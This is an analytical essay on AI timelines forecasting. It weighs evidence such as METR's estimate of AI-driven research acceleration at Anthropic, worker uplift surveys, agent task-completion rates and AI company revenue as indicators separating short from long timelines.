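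A more serious limitation is that many people with much longer timelines also expect the steady progress that the scenario describes up to early 2027, so a good grade on that part is weak evidence for the takeoff that follows. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with high confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027. Only one graded quantity, AI's contribution to AI research, bears directly on takeoff. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR's estimate now puts it five months ahead of the scenario.

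A survey run by the AI Digest shows how little short-range predictions separate the two camps. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 81% |
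| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were about as accurate as the half with longer timelines, whose very slight lead could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think the tests are a poor measure of how well AI can do real work.

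### Were other forecasters closer?

Progress has run at 75% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, but most other forecasts from the same period have underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, finished third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours at 50% success, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

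The 12-hour estimate was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra put more weight on the model's results on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

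*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), published in October, checked a wider range of predictions from the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters had expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that in April. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

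The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate of these forecasts, and even AI 2027 was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. If progress at 75% of the predicted pace is a reason to trust the scenario less, the forecasts that underestimated progress deserve at least as much doubt. Those forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

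## Which indicators would tell a short timeline from a long one?

GDP and employment are poor early tests of a short timeline. In AI 2027, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and builds a robot economy only in 2028, so unremarkable economic figures before then fit the scenario about as well as they fit a sceptic's forecast. An indicator helps only if short and long timelines imply different readings before the deadline. Otherwise the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the reading is weak evidence for either.

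### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct indicator is how much AI speeds up AI research. People with short timelines expect the speed-up to grow with each better model, while people with long timelines expect it to stay small, or to stop growing once researchers run short of computing power or good ideas.

The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI has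 risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

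The estimate depends a lot on the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% guess. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly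 due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

### From twice as fast to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues attribute 1.7-fold of the acceleration in METR's figure to AI, which is far from what their model predicted. Arithmetic gives about the same result, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

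They then estimated when a SAR would follow, using several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
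| Keep only the runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The last date moves later if the runs must also show an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely on data from one company, so an error in that data would shift all their results together.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would also require a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour. Models improve through better software and more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the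 square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure after several months is probably nearer ten.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold one that Anthropic staff reported in October, and would be far beyond what some well-informed people expected. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt called even a fourfold speed-up of all technical work very unlikely, and wrote that believing in one would radically shorten his timelines. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

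### Could something else explain it?

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed position. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out training compute as the cause but not experimental compute, the chips on which researchers test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is proportional to

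labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

In the model, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast if experimental compute were at twice its trend level, even without any more help from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks Anthropic has almost certainly added compute, because faster researchers can use more of it, and calculates that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

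Anthropic hasn't published its compute figures, so the extra compute is an inference from the company's incentives. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI is still part of the cause. Separating AI's contribution from that of extra compute still matters for a forecast, because better models can increase AI's contribution quickly, while a company that relies on more experiments has to keep finding more chips.

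Tadepalli also doubts the twelvefold uplift, which came from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji. The earlier explainer had used a sevenfold uplift to reproduce most of METR's result. In Greenblatt's formula, making labour seven times as fast multiplies software progress by about 2.9 (7^0.55), and losing 91% of a company's experimental compute would cancel that gain. By this reasoning, Anthropic's researchers should prefer losing 91% of that compute to losing their best models, but Tadepalli suspects they would disagree.

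When OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The same formula turns that into an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already adding.

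| Estimate | How many times faster people work |
|---|---|
| METR study of developers, February 2026 | 1.04–1.2 |
| OpenAI researchers' trade-offs, as converted by Tadepalli | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate for coding, August 2026 | 2 |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Cotra's inference from a doubling of overall progress | 10 |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 |

These figures cover different dates, companies and kinds of work, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide range. METR's own study probably gave too low a figure, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to take part. Self-reports are probably too high. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey was little use as evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people answer such questions inaccurately.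 Output counts are also unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produce eight times as many lines of code as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through problems at length. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, perhaps because the company got the same one-off boost later. This explanation fits METR's lower figure for all developers together, and METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. METR claims that AI sustains the faster pace now, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that.

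If Anthropic's acceleration came from a one-off boost, the company should keep improving at about twice its old pace in 2027, but if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should rise further. A steady pace through mid-2027 would count against a feedback loop. It would be weaker evidence against a SAR in 2027, because the straight-line method in Lifland and colleagues' forecast gives that date without further acceleration. A fall back towards the old pace would count against both.

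Uplift is a second indicator. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a simple model in which uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Under Kokotajlo's estimates, coding uplift starts at 2 and the doubling time is five months, so uplift should reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November, and 20, the level for an automated coder (AC), in May 2028. If researchers' trade-offs still imply an uplift below 2 next summer, short timelines will have lost much of their support. Another poll finding twelvefold uplift would add little evidence.

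METR's assessment, even if correct, covers only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this automation could come soon, but expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to be slow because AI would need data from fields where it is hard to collect. Tadepalli finds this plausible but is not sure of it. Nothing METR measured at Anthropic is evidence about that step, so the assessment supports Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a SAR much better than their 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028.

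### Can agents be trusted with real work?

An AI that does research by itself has to finish long tasks without someone checking each step. METR's time horizon is the usual measure of this. On METR's original plot, it doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

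However, the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range of little change, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, so correcting for this affects the early part of the trend far more than recent gains.

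A more serious problem is that most of the tasks have answers a computer can check. Companies train models heavily on such tasks, so even a forecaster with long timelines can expect the models to keep improving at them. Newsroom America reports that METR's update also included work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the harder tests and was not surprised by the results.

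*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's researchers delegated real tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help. Performance varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

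Two months before these results, in September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The results seem to conflict with this claim but don't contradict it, because an agent can complete some tasks of that length and still fail half of those that take an afternoon. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system would be less capable than a SAR, yet the target date is later than Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR.

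Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data undermines forecasts based on benchmarks. He converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with what the same models achieved inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model from any company available on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

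In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some delegated tasks are impossible. The first objection has some merit, since the benchmark side of his comparison is an estimate. Outsiders can't settle the second until Anthropic publishes comparable data, which Naam urges it to do.

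Impossible tasks could distort the comparison most. Suppose that 15% of the requests can't succeed, perhaps because the idea behind them is wrong. An agent then has to complete 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). OpenAI's figures fit this explanation somewhat. If its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes but still complete nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and something other than length may be causing many of the failures. Researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which hides some of the progress. So the factor of 33 probably exaggerates how far the models fall short, but Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a day doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone for a day.

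A few more doublings of METR's time horizon would be consistent with both short and long timelines. OpenAI's success rate on delegated tasks is a more useful indicator. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to finish nearly all such tasks unaided, so a rate still near 50% in the summer of 2027 would count against short timelines, unless the tasks had become much harder. Another round of AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff can't use would also count against short timelines, because a SAR has to be good at deciding what is worth testing.

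### Does revenue track capability?

Revenue is a useful indicator because customers pay for work they find useful, regardless of benchmark scores. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues used revenue as one of three ways to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) an AC would require. This method requires a forecaster to estimate how much revenue an AC would bring in and when revenue will reach that level. A reply on the team's behalf, under the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, suggests that one possible marker is when AI for coding is about to earn more than all software engineers combined.

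The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose engineers earn $2 trillion a year and AI coding tools bring in $50 billion. To match engineers' pay, the tools' revenue has to grow fortyfold, which takes 1.6 years if it grows tenfold a year and 2.7 years if it quadruples. Both rates are realistic. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, and asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

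According to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. That rate is about twice the $34.5 billion in revenue previously projected for all of 2027. But growth slowed after the first quarter. The rate rose at most 2.4-fold over the next four months, from at least $27 billion to $65 billion, after more than tripling in the previous three.

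You and Bye caution that Anthropic's growth can overstate the industry's because Anthropic had been overtaking OpenAI. The two companies' combined annual rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of the year and late August.

Revenue can lag behind capability because businesses take time to reorganise their work, a shortage of chips limits sales, and competition from open models pushes prices below what the work is worth to customers. Sales figures also leave out AI companies' own use of their models. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. A company close to a SAR might well keep more of its chips for research and sell less.

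Revenue can also grow quickly without AGI. A tool that makes millions of programmers a fifth faster is worth a great deal even if it can't replace any of them. Forecasters with long timelines can therefore explain rapid growth more easily than forecasters with short timelines can explain a slump. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue failed to double in 2027 while they were selling their best models and had spare chips, it would suggest that customers had run out of work they could trust AI to do. It would also leave less money for the compute the next models need.
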